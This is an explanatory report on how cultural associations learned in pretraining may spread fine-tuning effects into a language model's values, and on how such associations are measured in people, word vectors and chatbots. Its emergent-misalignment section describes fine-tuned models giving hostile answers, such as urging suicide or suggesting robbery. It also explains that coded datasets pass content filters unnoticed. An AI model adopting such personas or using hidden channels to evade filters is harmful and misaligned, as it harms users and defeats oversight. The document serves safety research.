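# Cultural associations and unintended value change in fine-tuned language models

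## The question and the ideas it rests on

A language model is a computer program that learns to continue text. Developers train it on a huge collection of documents, from which it picks up regularities in what people write, such as that Paris is in France, that "bread" comes before "butter", and that the nurse in a story is usually a "she". Some of these regularities are facts, some are prejudices, and many are habits of a culture, like the link in American writing between country music and conservative politics. A *cultural association* is a learned tendency to treat two things as going together because they appear together in people's writing, regardless of whether the link is true or anyone approves of it.

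Most organisations train a model further after that first round of training, using a small dataset, so that it writes in a house style, for example, or answers questions about tax. If the dataset covers one half of a cultural association, the model's responses on the other half may change too, even though that half is not in the dataset. For example, a model trained to talk about music like a country fan might start to give different answers about immigration. Such a change on topics absent from the training data is called *spillover*. Researchers have not settled whether cultural associations cause spillover, or whether it extends to a model's values, and most of the evidence dates from 2025 and 2026.

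### How a model comes to link nurses with women

The first round of training is *pretraining*. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every *token* (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next would have received a slightly higher probability. This process repeats across trillions of tokens. If sentences about nurses contain "she" more often than "he", weights that favour "she" after "nurse" produce better predictions, so training tends towards those weights. Nobody programs this association into the model, and the procedure doesn't distinguish stereotypes from facts.

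Most companies keep their pretraining text secret, which makes the process hard to check. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, avoided this problem by using OLMo 7B, a small model whose makers also released its training corpus, Dolma. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted how often male and female words appeared in the same sentence as the name of the job. Female words were in the majority for only 28 occupations, with homemaker the highest at 84.8%. They then had the model continue neutral openings such as "On a typical day, the [occupation] ..." and counted the gendered words in its continuations.

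The researchers' summary score is the average distance between the observed gender split and a reference split. With two genders and an even split as the reference, the distance for each occupation is |p − 0.5|, where p is the female share. The corpus sample scored 0.25, equivalent to a split of 75 to 25, and the pretrained model scored 0.35. So the model reproduced the lean of its text and apparently exaggerated it. The comparison is a little uneven, because the researchers discarded every model response that mixed male and female words but counted the corpus sentence by sentence. Two versions of OLMo with extra training in following instructions scored 0.21 and 0.25. The second version matched the corpus's score, but it over-represented women in most occupations, where the corpus had under-represented them. Later training had moved the association a long way, which the average score doesn't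 show because it ignores the direction of the lean.

### Fine-tuning and few-shot prompting

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, describes the main ways of adapting a pretrained model. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a chosen dataset, which changes the model's weights. *Few-shot prompting* leaves the weights unchanged. The user puts a few worked examples into the prompt, the text that the model receives, and the model follows their pattern. The effect lasts only as long as the examples stay in the prompt.

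In 2020, fine-tuning typically took thousands of examples or more. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, needed between 50 and 200 to shift GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. A hospital with 200 sample answers about nursing rotas could therefore train on all of them, or paste five into the prompt. Pasting takes little effort and is easy to undo, so researchers also use it as a *few-shot preview*, in which they show the original model a few of the training examples to predict which way fine-tuning would shift it.

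Brown and colleagues also warned that a large model trained on a narrow dataset has more opportunity to learn spurious correlations, patterns that hold in the data but have nothing to do with the task. They worried that benchmark scores would overstate the model's ability. The cultural case is a related problem, except that the correlation is in the pretraining text and the fine-tuning data contain only one side of it.

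### How researchers measure a model's values

In this report, a *value* is a stable pattern in what a model approves, recommends or chooses across many questions. The definition covers only outputs and implies nothing about whether the model has an inner life.

One way to measure values is to ask open questions and score the answers. Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so researchers usually give the job to a *judge model*, a second language model with a scoring guide. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a study from OpenAI, put 44 prompts to each model, among them a question about what it would do as ruler of the world. Their judge flagged answers that showed malicious intent towards humans or promoted illegal or unethical acts, and the researchers checked a sample of the flagged answers themselves. Graham, Stevinson and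 Barsheshat had their judge score political lean instead. For each question they computed

Δ = s̄(fine-tuned model) − s̄(original model),

where s̄ is the average score over repeated answers. They also asked about matters such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. These were *negative controls*, questions on which the hypothesis predicts no change.

The other way is to use a forced choice. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues gave a model two statements, that AI should help humanity (A) or that it should take over (B), and measured the probability it assigned to the letter B. This method needs no judge. Questionnaires written for people can serve the same purpose. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison of five GPT models with national survey data. All five gave answers close to those of English-speaking and Protestant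 European countries, whatever cultural setting the prompt specified.

Each method has faults. A judge model may be politically biased. Models often give noncommittal answers to survey questions, so Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, rewrote the questions as practical dilemmas and examined the probabilities behind the answers. A forced choice produces an apparent preference even when the model has none. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that made models choose which country's citizens to save and found that they seemed to favour some nationalities. When a second group added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

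Their own remedy was to write 175 questions that leave little room for ambiguity or indifference, collect 20 answers to each, and have a judge sort the answers into positions that one speaker couldn't sincerely hold together. Ordinary OpenAI and Anthropic models averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question, which gives some idea of how much stability one can require before calling a pattern a value.

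### Knowing, expecting, acting and approving

A model can connect "nurse" and "woman" in four different ways, and people discussing bias often conflate them. The verbs below are shorthand for kinds of output.

| | What the model does | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing | Asked which sex people tend to picture as a nurse, it answers "female" | Neither an association nor a value |
| Expecting | Asked to continue a story about a nurse, it writes "she" | An association |
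| Acting | Given equally good applications from Sara and John for a nursing post, it recommends Sara | A value, if the lean recurs across many such choices |
| Approving | Asked whether nursing ought to be women's work, it agrees | A value, if it agrees consistently |

Knowing a stereotype is harmless by itself and often useful, since a model needs that knowledge to point out the stereotype in a job advertisement. Expecting people to fit the stereotype is less clear-cut. Most nurses are women, so "she" may be a reasonable guess for a nurse, but expectations can also have little basis in fact. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), people and models interpreted abstract art and inkblots, then predicted how members of various social groups would interpret them. People's own interpretations had little to do with their demographic group,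 and their predictions moderately exaggerated the group differences. The models' predictions bore hardly any relation to the real answers, even after fine-tuning on those answers.

A model can easily expect an association without approving of it. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), Bai and colleagues gave models a list of words and had them write one of two labels beside each. Models that passed direct tests of bias still paired the words and labels in stereotyped ways. *Could you be wrong* (2025) describes a version of this test with the names Sara and John. When prompted to reconsider in the same conversation, ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its own pairings.

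How a model acts can also differ from what it approves of. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) found that nearly all the models overtly described African Americans more favourably than the stereotypes people report. But when given text in African American English, the models showed covert stereotypes that most resembled those people had reported in 1933 or 1951. As the title indicates, the covert stereotypes were the ones that showed up in decisions.

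A high score on an association test is therefore evidence of what a model expects, but not of what it recommends or endorses. Likewise, if fine-tuning changes "he" to "she" in a model's stories about nurses, it has changed an association, but more evidence is needed to show whether it has changed anything else.

### The insecure-code experiment

Much of the interest in the unintended effects of fine-tuning goes back to a result that Betley and colleagues made public in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole and did not mention it. They had removed the comments from the code and searched it for references to security, though the word "payload" remained five times in ordinary function calls. They then asked the model 8 main questions and 48 preregistered ones,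 all unrelated to programming. Some answers were malicious, including ones that told the user to commit suicide. Broadly harmful or hostile answers after fine-tuning on a narrow dataset are called *emergent misalignment*. *Nature* published the study in 2026 as *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, along with the referees' reports and the replies.

The controls matter more than the headline:

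- Training on secure code did not produce the effect.
- Training on the same insecure code did not produce it either, if the user in each example had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.
- A "jailbroken" model, fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, behaved quite differently. The insecure-code model had not simply lost its habit of refusing.
- Examples of insecure code in the prompt, without any training, did not produce the effect.

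In the security-class control, the code is identical in both datasets, so the code alone cannot explain the hostility. A natural reading is that training favoured a *persona* (the kind of speaker whose answers the model produces) that would quietly insert a vulnerability into someone's program unasked, and that such a speaker tends to be unpleasant in other ways. One referee thought this too quick, because the mention of a class might just be a strong benign cue that overrides the effect without any inference about motives. A later test on base models, which have had no training as assistants, gives the persona reading some support. Misaligned answers ran at about 58% when the speaker who supplied the insecure code was labelled "assistant", but stayed below 6% with the neutral label "User_2".

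The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. In the original study, a referee noted, every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the pre-registered questions only about 3% of the time or less. Newer models are more susceptible. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment in four model families, with 30 answers to each of the 8 main questions and a judge that scored alignment from 0 to 100:

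| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on secure code did no damage to the two OpenAI models. The two Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, lost 11 and 5 points after it, so part of their decline seems to come from this kind of fine-tuning in general.

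Wang and colleagues got the same result without code, by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Correct advice on those subjects did not produce it. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, after training on faulty car-maintenance advice, answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. But all of this advice was synthetic. With human-written data, Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

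It is less clear that the insecure-code model has acquired values, because some of what looks like a new outlook may be the lack of a stable one. In the coherence study, Graham and colleagues asked an insecure-code version of GPT-4.1 who it was 20 times and got five incompatible identities. The model's score on a test of school mathematics had also fallen by 16 points. Costa and Vicente found that when a fine-tuned model played a fixed character, its repeated answers to the same question became less stable, by 75% on their measure after training on insecure code. Training on secure code reduced stability by 60%, so malice does not explain most of the effect.

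The model became hostile even though the dataset contained no hostile sentences. OpenAI's account suggests asking "What sort of person would excel at the task we're training on", and then how that person would behave elsewhere. This reasoning isn't limited to bad behaviour. People who share a taste in music or a view of taxation also tend to share other opinions, and pretraining text contains many examples of this overlap. In their original study, Betley and colleagues also found emergent misalignment after training on a second dataset, which consisted of number sequences with sinister connotations. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat have since found broad political shifts after training on slanted but defensible answers about economics and on talk about musical taste.

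### The argument in five premises

The claim that cultural associations carry fine-tuning's effects into a model's values breaks down into five steps.

1. Models hold cultural associations. They link nurse with woman, or country music with conservatism, roughly as people's texts do. The counts from Dolma and OLMo support this for jobs and gender; other associations need tests of their own.
2. Training on one side of an association moves the other. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on answers about nursing and the model then describes more of its characters as women, although no answer mentioned sex, that would be an instance. Almost any fine-tuning shifts a model somewhat, so a comparable dataset without the cultural link has to produce less of the change.
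3. The movement reaches values and not only wording. More "she" in stories is not enough. The model has to favour Sara over John more often, or agree more readily that nursing is women's work, and do so across many questions.
4. Association scores taken before training predict where the movement will occur and how large it will be. Strong links should give large spillover and absent links none. A score can describe the original model accurately and still fail at this.
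5. The route can therefore be audited. Someone with access to the dataset and the model could work out which associations the data touch, test the topics at the far end of them, and catch an unwanted change before release.

Steps 1 to 3 describe a mechanism, and steps 4 and 5 describe a way to detect it. Premise 2 is the most vulnerable to rival explanations. Training might change the persona as a whole, in which case tastes and opinions would shift together without a link between any two concepts causing the shift. In a suggestive experiment, Dang and colleagues pushed a model along one of the two main cultural dimensions in the World Values Survey, a long-running international opinion survey. The model moved along the other dimension as well, and the coupling resembled the correlation among human respondents. They intervened on the model's internal activity without retraining it, so the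 finding applies to fine-tuning only by analogy.

Even if premise 4 fails, a weaker form of premise 5 could hold. An auditor could still test the fine-tuned model on a long list of topics, without knowing in advance which ones to suspect.

### In what sense the channel is hidden

The data pass content filters. Betley and colleagues told the referees that OpenAI's safety classifiers for fine-tuning data had not flagged their datasets as malicious, and the economics answers of Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat also passed moderation. These filters check examples for slurs, threats or dangerous instructions. They miss associations because an association connects an example with something outside the dataset.

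The trainer does not see the link either. A hospital that wants better answers about rotas will test the model on rotas and is unlikely to ask it whom to hire. The link may also come from a culture other than the trainer's. A developer in Copenhagen, for example, may not know what a fondness for country music suggests in Texas.

Fine-tuning can also change a model in more obscure ways than through cultural associations. *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (Hughes, 2026) reports experiments in which models picked up violent tendencies from other models' training data that contained no reference to violence, through signals the researchers could not explain. A cultural link should be easier to find, because it comes from what people write, and a reader who knows the culture can often name it once someone thinks to ask.

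## Measuring associations in people and in word vectors

The argument's first premise is that models hold cultural associations. Psychologists measured such associations in people long before chatbots existed. An *association test* is any procedure that scores how strongly a person or a model links two sets of concepts. The best-known test for people infers the links from reaction times. In 2016 computer scientists adapted it to word vectors, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. Many later tests for language models build on that adaptation.

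### The Implicit Association Test

Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*, introduced the *Implicit Association Test*, or IAT. It relies on the fact that people sort words faster when two categories they already link share a response key. The participant sits at a computer and presses a left or a right key for each word that appears:

1. Sort flowers from insects, with "tulip" on the left key and "wasp" on the right.
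2. Sort pleasant words from unpleasant ones, with "happy" on the left and "rotten" on the right.
3. Do both tasks at once. Flowers and pleasant words share the left key, and insects and unpleasant words share the right.
4. Sort flowers from insects again, with the keys swapped.
5. Do both tasks at once with the new keys, so that insects now share a key with pleasant words.

Most people slow down at step 5. The original score is the average reaction time for the awkward pairing minus the average for the easy one. Among 32 students, the score was 167 milliseconds for flowers and insects and 186 for musical instruments and weapons. Half the students did the awkward pairing first, because the pairing people learn first has an advantage.

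A score in milliseconds has a flaw, which is that slow people get bigger differences. Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, compared many scoring rules on tens of thousands of tests from a public website and recommended one they called *D*. It divides each person's time difference by the spread of that person's own reaction times. Each combined task now has a practice block and a test block, and

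D = ½ × (difference in practice ÷ SD in practice + difference in test ÷ SD in test),

where SD is the standard deviation of all the person's times in the two blocks concerned. Here is an invented participant:

| | Flowers with pleasant | Insects with pleasant | Difference | SD | Difference ÷ SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 780 ms | 900 ms | 120 ms | 300 ms | 0.40 |
| Test | 700 ms | 850 ms | 150 ms | 250 ms | 0.60 |

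D is the average of the last column, 0.50. Someone who took twice as long over every word would have a difference of 300 ms in the test blocks, but the SD would also double, so D would still be 0.50. In *The Implicit Association Test's D Measure Can Minimize a Cognitive Skill Confound*, Cai, Sriram and colleagues reanalysed data in which the millisecond scores were correlated with people's general speed. The correlation disappeared when they used D.

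Either way, the score is a comparison. This participant may love flowers, or may just dislike insects more.

### Personal attitude or cultural knowledge

Psychologists disagree about what the IAT measures. In the third experiment of the 1998 paper, 26 White American students sorted first names typical of White and of Black Americans. All but one were faster when the White names shared a key with pleasant words. Nineteen of the 26 had rated the two groups equally or rated Black people more favourably, yet 18 of those 19 had pro-White scores. Greenwald and colleagues suggested that the test could reveal attitudes that people disavow. They also considered whether the students favoured the White names because they knew them better, since people tend to like what is familiar. Familiarity can't explain the flower result, though, because the insect words are more common in English than the flower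 words.

Karpinski and Hilton (2001), in *Attitudes and the Implicit Association Test*, proposed that an IAT score reflects the associations a person has been exposed to, whether or not they endorse them. They gave students an IAT on apples and candy bars, and more than 90% linked apples more strongly with pleasant words. When a subset rated the two snacks directly, about a third preferred apples, a third candy bars, and a third had no preference. The IAT also did not predict which snack a student took. Karpinski and Hilton's explanation was that people hear almost nothing bad about apples but are warned about fat and tooth decay from candy bars.

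Another of their studies is a rough human parallel to fine-tuning. Fifty students read 200 word pairs in what they thought was a memory experiment. Half saw "elderly" paired with words like "love" and "peace", and "youth" paired with words like "filth" and "murder". The other half saw the reverse. In the first group, the usual IAT preference for youth shrank. In the second, it didn't change, perhaps because it was already at its maximum. The two groups' stated attitudes to old and young people did not differ afterwards. So reading a short series of word pairs apparently changed an association without changing approval. If models responded to training in the same way, premise 3 would fail.

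This evidence is weak, however. The key result became only marginally significant when the researchers transformed the reaction times in the standard way. They also measured stated attitudes only once, after the word pairs, so they could not tell whether any individual's attitude had changed.

Nosek and Hansen, in *The associations in our heads belong to us*, replied with seven studies and 107,709 participants. IAT scores were related to people's stated attitudes, strongly on some topics and weakly on others, and those attitudes accounted for the relationship between the scores and cultural knowledge. In the 2003 website data, the correlation with stated attitudes was 0.69 for a test on George W. Bush and Al Gore, 0.29 for race, 0.20 for gender and science, and 0.11 for age. One reading is that the test reflects personal opinion where people have made up their minds, as they have about presidential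 candidates, and something less personal where they haven't.

*The Bias of Crowds* (Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg, 2017) concludes that IAT scores reveal more about the situations people live in than about the people themselves. One person's score is unstable from one occasion to the next, but the average for a place is much steadier. A language model learns from the writing of millions of people, so it resembles the crowd more than any member of it. Even if the IAT measures a student's personal attitude, a model can learn from text only what its writers tend to mention together.

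### From co-occurrence to distance

A *word vector*, or word embedding, represents a word by the company it keeps. The simplest version counts how often other words appear nearby. Suppose a tiny collection of text gives these counts:

| | Near "she" | Near "hospital" | Near "pipe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| midwife | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| plumber | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Each row is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow pointing from the origin to the position (8, 9, 0) and so on. The usual measure of closeness is the *cosine* of the angle between two arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:

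cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|).

For "nurse" and "midwife", the numerator is 8×9 + 9×5 + 0×0 = 117, the lengths are 12.04 and 10.30, and the cosine is 0.94. For "nurse" and "plumber", the cosine is 0.07.

Real systems start from far more text and compress the result into about 300 numbers per word. GloVe, a widely used method from 2014, produced one set of vectors from 840 billion words of web text. Compression strengthens the pattern, as raw co-occurrence gave much weaker results in early experiments. Compression also preserves relationships between words. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) gives the standard examples: the step from "Spain" to "Madrid" matches the step from "France" to "Paris", and "king" relates to "man" as "queen" relates to "woman".

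In the little table, "nurse" and "midwife" are close because they share neighbours, although the table has no record of the two words appearing together. In the same way, "banjo" could end up near "Republican" if both often appear near "church" and "Tennessee", even if no writer used both words in one sentence. A search for sentences that state the link would then find nothing.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

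In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) adapted the IAT to word vectors, using cosine similarity instead of reaction time to measure association. They called this the *Word Embedding Association Test* (WEAT). The version published in *Science*, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017), dropped "necessarily" from the title.

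The test needs two equal-sized sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. The association of a single word w is its average closeness to A minus its average closeness to B:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B.

The test statistic S adds up s over the words in X and subtracts the total for Y. The effect size d is the difference between the two averages, divided by the standard deviation of s across all the target words:

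d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) ÷ SD of s over X and Y together.

It can't exceed 2.

Suppose X contains three words from country music, Y three from jazz, A the words "conservative" and "Republican", and B the words "liberal" and "Democrat". All the cosines are invented. If "fiddle" has cosines of 0.34 and 0.28 with the words in A, the average is 0.31. If it has 0.20 and 0.18 with the words in B, the average is 0.19, so s is 0.12. The full set might look like this:

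| Word | Set | Average cosine with A | Average cosine with B | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fiddle | X | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| rodeo | X | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| banjo | X | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| trombone | Y | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| saxophone | Y | 0.17 | 0.23 | −0.06 |
| bebop | Y | 0.12 | 0.22 | −0.10 |

The country words total 0.24 and the jazz words −0.12, so S = 0.36. The averages are 0.08 and −0.04, and the standard deviation of all six values is 0.079, so d = 0.12 ÷ 0.079 ≈ 1.52.

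A *permutation test* then checks whether an arbitrary grouping of the words would produce as large an S. Six words can be divided into a first and a second group of three in 20 ways. Only one of these, which swaps "banjo" and "trombone", produces a larger S (0.40) than the real division, so the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. A p-value based on so few words is weak evidence at best. The original flower and insect lists have 25 words each, which allows more than 100 trillion divisions.

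### What the vectors contained

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues ran the test on GloVe vectors with word lists from earlier psychological studies. Every result went in the same direction as the human one:

| Comparison | IAT effect size | People tested | WEAT effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, by pleasantness | 1.35 | 32 | 1.50 |
| Instruments and weapons, by pleasantness | 1.66 | 32 | 1.53 |
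| European American and African American names, by pleasantness | 1.17 | 26 | 1.41 |
| Male and female names, by career and family | 0.72 | 38,797 | 1.81 |
| Maths and arts, by gender | 0.82 | 28,108 | 1.06 |
| Science and arts, by gender | 1.47 | 83 | 1.24 |

The researchers warned against comparing IAT and WEAT effect sizes across the rows, so the larger WEAT effect size for careers does not show that web text is more sexist about careers than people are. An IAT effect size depends on how much people differ from one another, while a WEAT effect size depends on how much words differ. The researchers described their tests as "loosely analogous to population-level IATs", with one average for everyone who wrote the text and no measure of the variation between writers.

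The vectors' associations also track facts about the world. For 50 occupations, they compared the gender association of the word with the percentage of women in the job, using 2015 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The correlation was 0.90. For 50 first names that both sexes use, such as Kelly and Jamie, the correlation with 1990 census figures was 0.84. The same vectors that give a good estimate of the percentage of librarians who are women also associate Brad more closely than Darnell with pleasant words.

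Premise 1 therefore has good support for word vectors, at least for the associations that psychologists had already documented. Those associations are a narrow selection and include nothing like the link between country music and conservatism.

### Music, sport and social class

Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2019), in *The Geometry of Culture*, extended the method beyond social groups. They subtracted the vector for "poor" from the vector for "rich", did the same for other pairs of words contrasting wealth and poverty, and averaged the results to get an axis from poverty to wealth. They built axes for gender and race in the same way. Any word has a position on each axis, so they could place sports, kinds of music, foods and vehicles by class, gender and race at once. They then had Americans rate such items on the same scales, and the ratings broadly agreed with the positions.

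Fine-tuning raises questions about this type of link. A *coded dataset* is a set of training examples that never state a group identity or ideology but are culturally linked to one. For example, a thousand friendly answers about golf might suggest a social class without mentioning money. Kozlowski and colleagues provide evidence that ordinary text contains enough information to connect golf with class. Their axes did not include political allegiance, so links to politics need a separate test.

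They also traced the associations through a century of books. The markers of class changed with the economy, while the basic dimensions of class stayed stable. A list of class markers from one decade may therefore miss those of another, and a model trained on text from many decades could have learned some links its users no longer recognise.

### Technical objections

The choice of words can decide the result. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues guarded against this by taking every list from the study they were replicating. Borrowed lists can still contain mistakes. The insect list includes the spider, the tarantula and the centipede, which are not insects, and Karpinski and Hilton replaced "spider" with "fly" after several participants pointed out the mistake. It made little difference there, but a researcher who wanted a particular result could push the test toward it by choosing the words. *Understanding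 Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) shows that the WEAT is easy to manipulate with very short lists. With one word in each target list, the effect size is always 2 or −2, however small the difference between the two words' associations.

Longer lists make this harder, but they don't fix a related problem. The effect size measures how cleanly the two sets separate, not how strong the association is. If every s in the country and jazz table were a tenth as large, d would still be 1.52. This matters for anyone who hopes to use the effect size to predict how far fine-tuning will move a model.

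Word vectors represent some concepts poorly because each spelling gets one vector, which mixes all its meanings. Some names, like Will, are also ordinary words, so Caliskan-Islam and colleagues discarded the 20% of their candidate names whose vectors looked least like those of names. The music genre "country" is a harder case because the word usually means a nation. "Country music" would avoid the ambiguity, but these vectors cover only single words.

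Word frequency complicates both kinds of test. Some African American names from the IAT were too rare in the web text to use, so the researchers dropped them along with an equal number of European American names. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics Based on Word Embeddings*, shuffled the words of their text, which destroys any real association. Measures based on word vectors still tended to score common words as male, while a measure based directly on co-occurrence counts showed no clear dependence on frequency. Part of any gender score may therefore be an artefact of frequency, and comparisons between common and rare names are suspect for a similar reason. But frequency is unlikely to explain everything. The flower words scored as more pleasant than the insect words despite being rarer, and it is hard to see how frequency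 alone could produce a correlation of 0.90 with employment statistics.

Another weakness of the IAT is its low reliability. When Greenwald and colleagues split the test into two parts in 2003, the parts correlated at about 0.6 on average, which is too low to judge one person confidently. Scores also fall after a person's first IAT and depend on the order of the tasks. In the first experiment of 1998, the average effect was 223 ms when the easy pairing came first and 129 ms when it came second. Extra practice before the second pairing reduces this order effect. Averages over thousands of people are much steadier than single scores.

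A test on the same word vectors gives the same result every time, so the equivalent check is to repeat it on vectors trained on different text with a different method. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues did this with vectors trained on Google News. Every association was again significant, and the gender scores of occupations in the two sets of vectors correlated at 0.88.

### What a high score leaves open

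*Approval.* The website that supplied the 2003 data told visitors that many people with an automatic preference for White faces are not prejudiced in the ordinary sense, because they do not endorse negative attitudes or discrimination. This distinction does not apply to word vectors, which can't endorse anything. An essay that condemns the idea of nursing as women's work and one that defends it both put "nurse" and "women" close together, so the WEAT cannot distinguish them.

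The cause of an association can't be determined from its WEAT score alone. The link between occupations and gender in text may reflect who does the jobs, or stereotypes may influence who applies for them. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues thought that each might reinforce the other. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* develops a method for finding the sources of a biased score. The WEAT also measures only a finished set of vectors, so it can't be used to test premise 2, which claims that fine-tuning on "banjo" would move "Republican" as well.

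*Use in decisions.* In a field experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical apart from the names. Résumés with European American names received 50% more interview offers than those with African American names. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues ran the WEAT on the names from that experiment and found that the European American names were closer to pleasant words, with effect sizes of 1.50 and 1.28 on two sets of attribute words. But they assumed that closeness to pleasant words could stand in for an interview offer, and did not test a program that read résumés or rejected applicants.

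They did describe how an association could affect an outcome. A crude program might rate film reviews by adding up the pleasantness of every word, including names. A review that named European American actors would then score higher than the same review with African American names. A program that ignored names would avoid that particular bias, even if it used the same vectors, so the effect of an association in the vectors depends on how a program uses them.

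In a text-generating model, many more steps separate the vectors from the output. Lin and Li (2025), in *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, describe how the models' many layers made their internal representations hard to interpret, so researchers turned towards tests that use prompts. Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, report that earlier measures taken inside language models were only weakly related to real-world associations, including those in the text the models wrote.

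## Measuring associations in models that generate text

The WEAT needs one fixed vector per word. In a modern language model, the numbers that represent "nurse" change with the sentence around it, so a researcher must choose which to compare. With a closed model such as GPT-4, outsiders can't see those numbers. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) compares these outsiders to psychologists before modern brain research, who had to infer what happens in the mind from people's behaviour.

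Asking the model directly doesn't work well either. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, the published version of their word-list study, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first gave GPT-4 standard bias tests. Some questions didn't include enough information to answer, such as which of two unemployed people hadn't worked hard enough, and GPT-4 correctly declined to choose 98% of the time. It also overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people". Developers train chat models to respond this way, so a good result may show only that the training worked on questions of that kind.

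Researchers have therefore built tests that never ask about the association. Some use what the model writes, and others use the probabilities behind it.

### The prompted word association test

Bai and colleagues' test puts a shuffled list of words into the prompt, half from one set and half from another, along with two labels such as "Julia" and "Ben". The model has to write one label after each word, and the prompt gives no rule for choosing. In a test on gender and science, GPT-4 sorted 14 school subjects like this:

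| Label | Arts and humanities | Sciences |
|---|---|---|
| girl | English, literature, humanities, arts, music | biology, chemistry |
| boy | history, philosophy | maths, physics, engineering, geology, astronomy |

The score adds two shares and subtracts 1:

bias = (humanities words ÷ all words labelled "girl") + (science words ÷ all words labelled "boy") − 1.

Here the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. A score of 1 means the model followed the stereotype for every word, 0 means it leaned neither way, and −1 means it reversed the stereotype for every word.

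The paper's worked example and printed formula use different denominators. In the example, Julia gets 3 of the 7 wedding words and Ben gets 6 of the 7 office words. The example divides by the size of each word set, for a score of 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29. The printed formula divides by the number of words each label received, which would give 3/4 + 6/10 − 1 = 0.35. The two versions agree whenever the labels get equal numbers of words. Dividing by the size of the set is safer, because the printed formula divides by zero if a model writes the same label after every word.

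Bai and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the open Llama family on 21 stereotypes, most of them from IATs for people. Averaged over the models, 19 of the 21 showed a significant lean, the exceptions being Asian and Hispanic names. The lean on sexual orientation was favourable. In one response, GPT-4 put all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black", a score of 1. Larger models tended to have higher scores. None of the models refused the word lists, although they refused some related requests for decisions.

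The researchers also checked the scores against a vector test. They couldn't use GPT-4's own vectors, so they used vectors from two other OpenAI models. The correlation was 0.36 across individual prompts and 0.72 when they averaged the prompts for each stereotype. Vectors are therefore a fair guide to which stereotypes are strong in a model's answers, but a poor guide to how it will answer any one prompt.

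Bai and colleagues warn against comparing these scores with human IAT scores, because the IAT relies on reaction times and the model writes out its pairings. The scores are also ambiguous, because a model with no rule for choosing might treat the exercise as a request for the conventional pairings. Its score would then reflect knowledge of the stereotype rather than an expectation.

### What changes when a model reasons first

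Many newer models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word association test with and without this step, on the 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias. They ran each test 50 times and averaged the scores:

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
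|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 (OpenAI) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The OpenAI row compares two different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole drop. The largest drop is in the Claude row, which compares one model with reasoning switched on and off. Llama had no such switch, so the researchers told it to think step by step.

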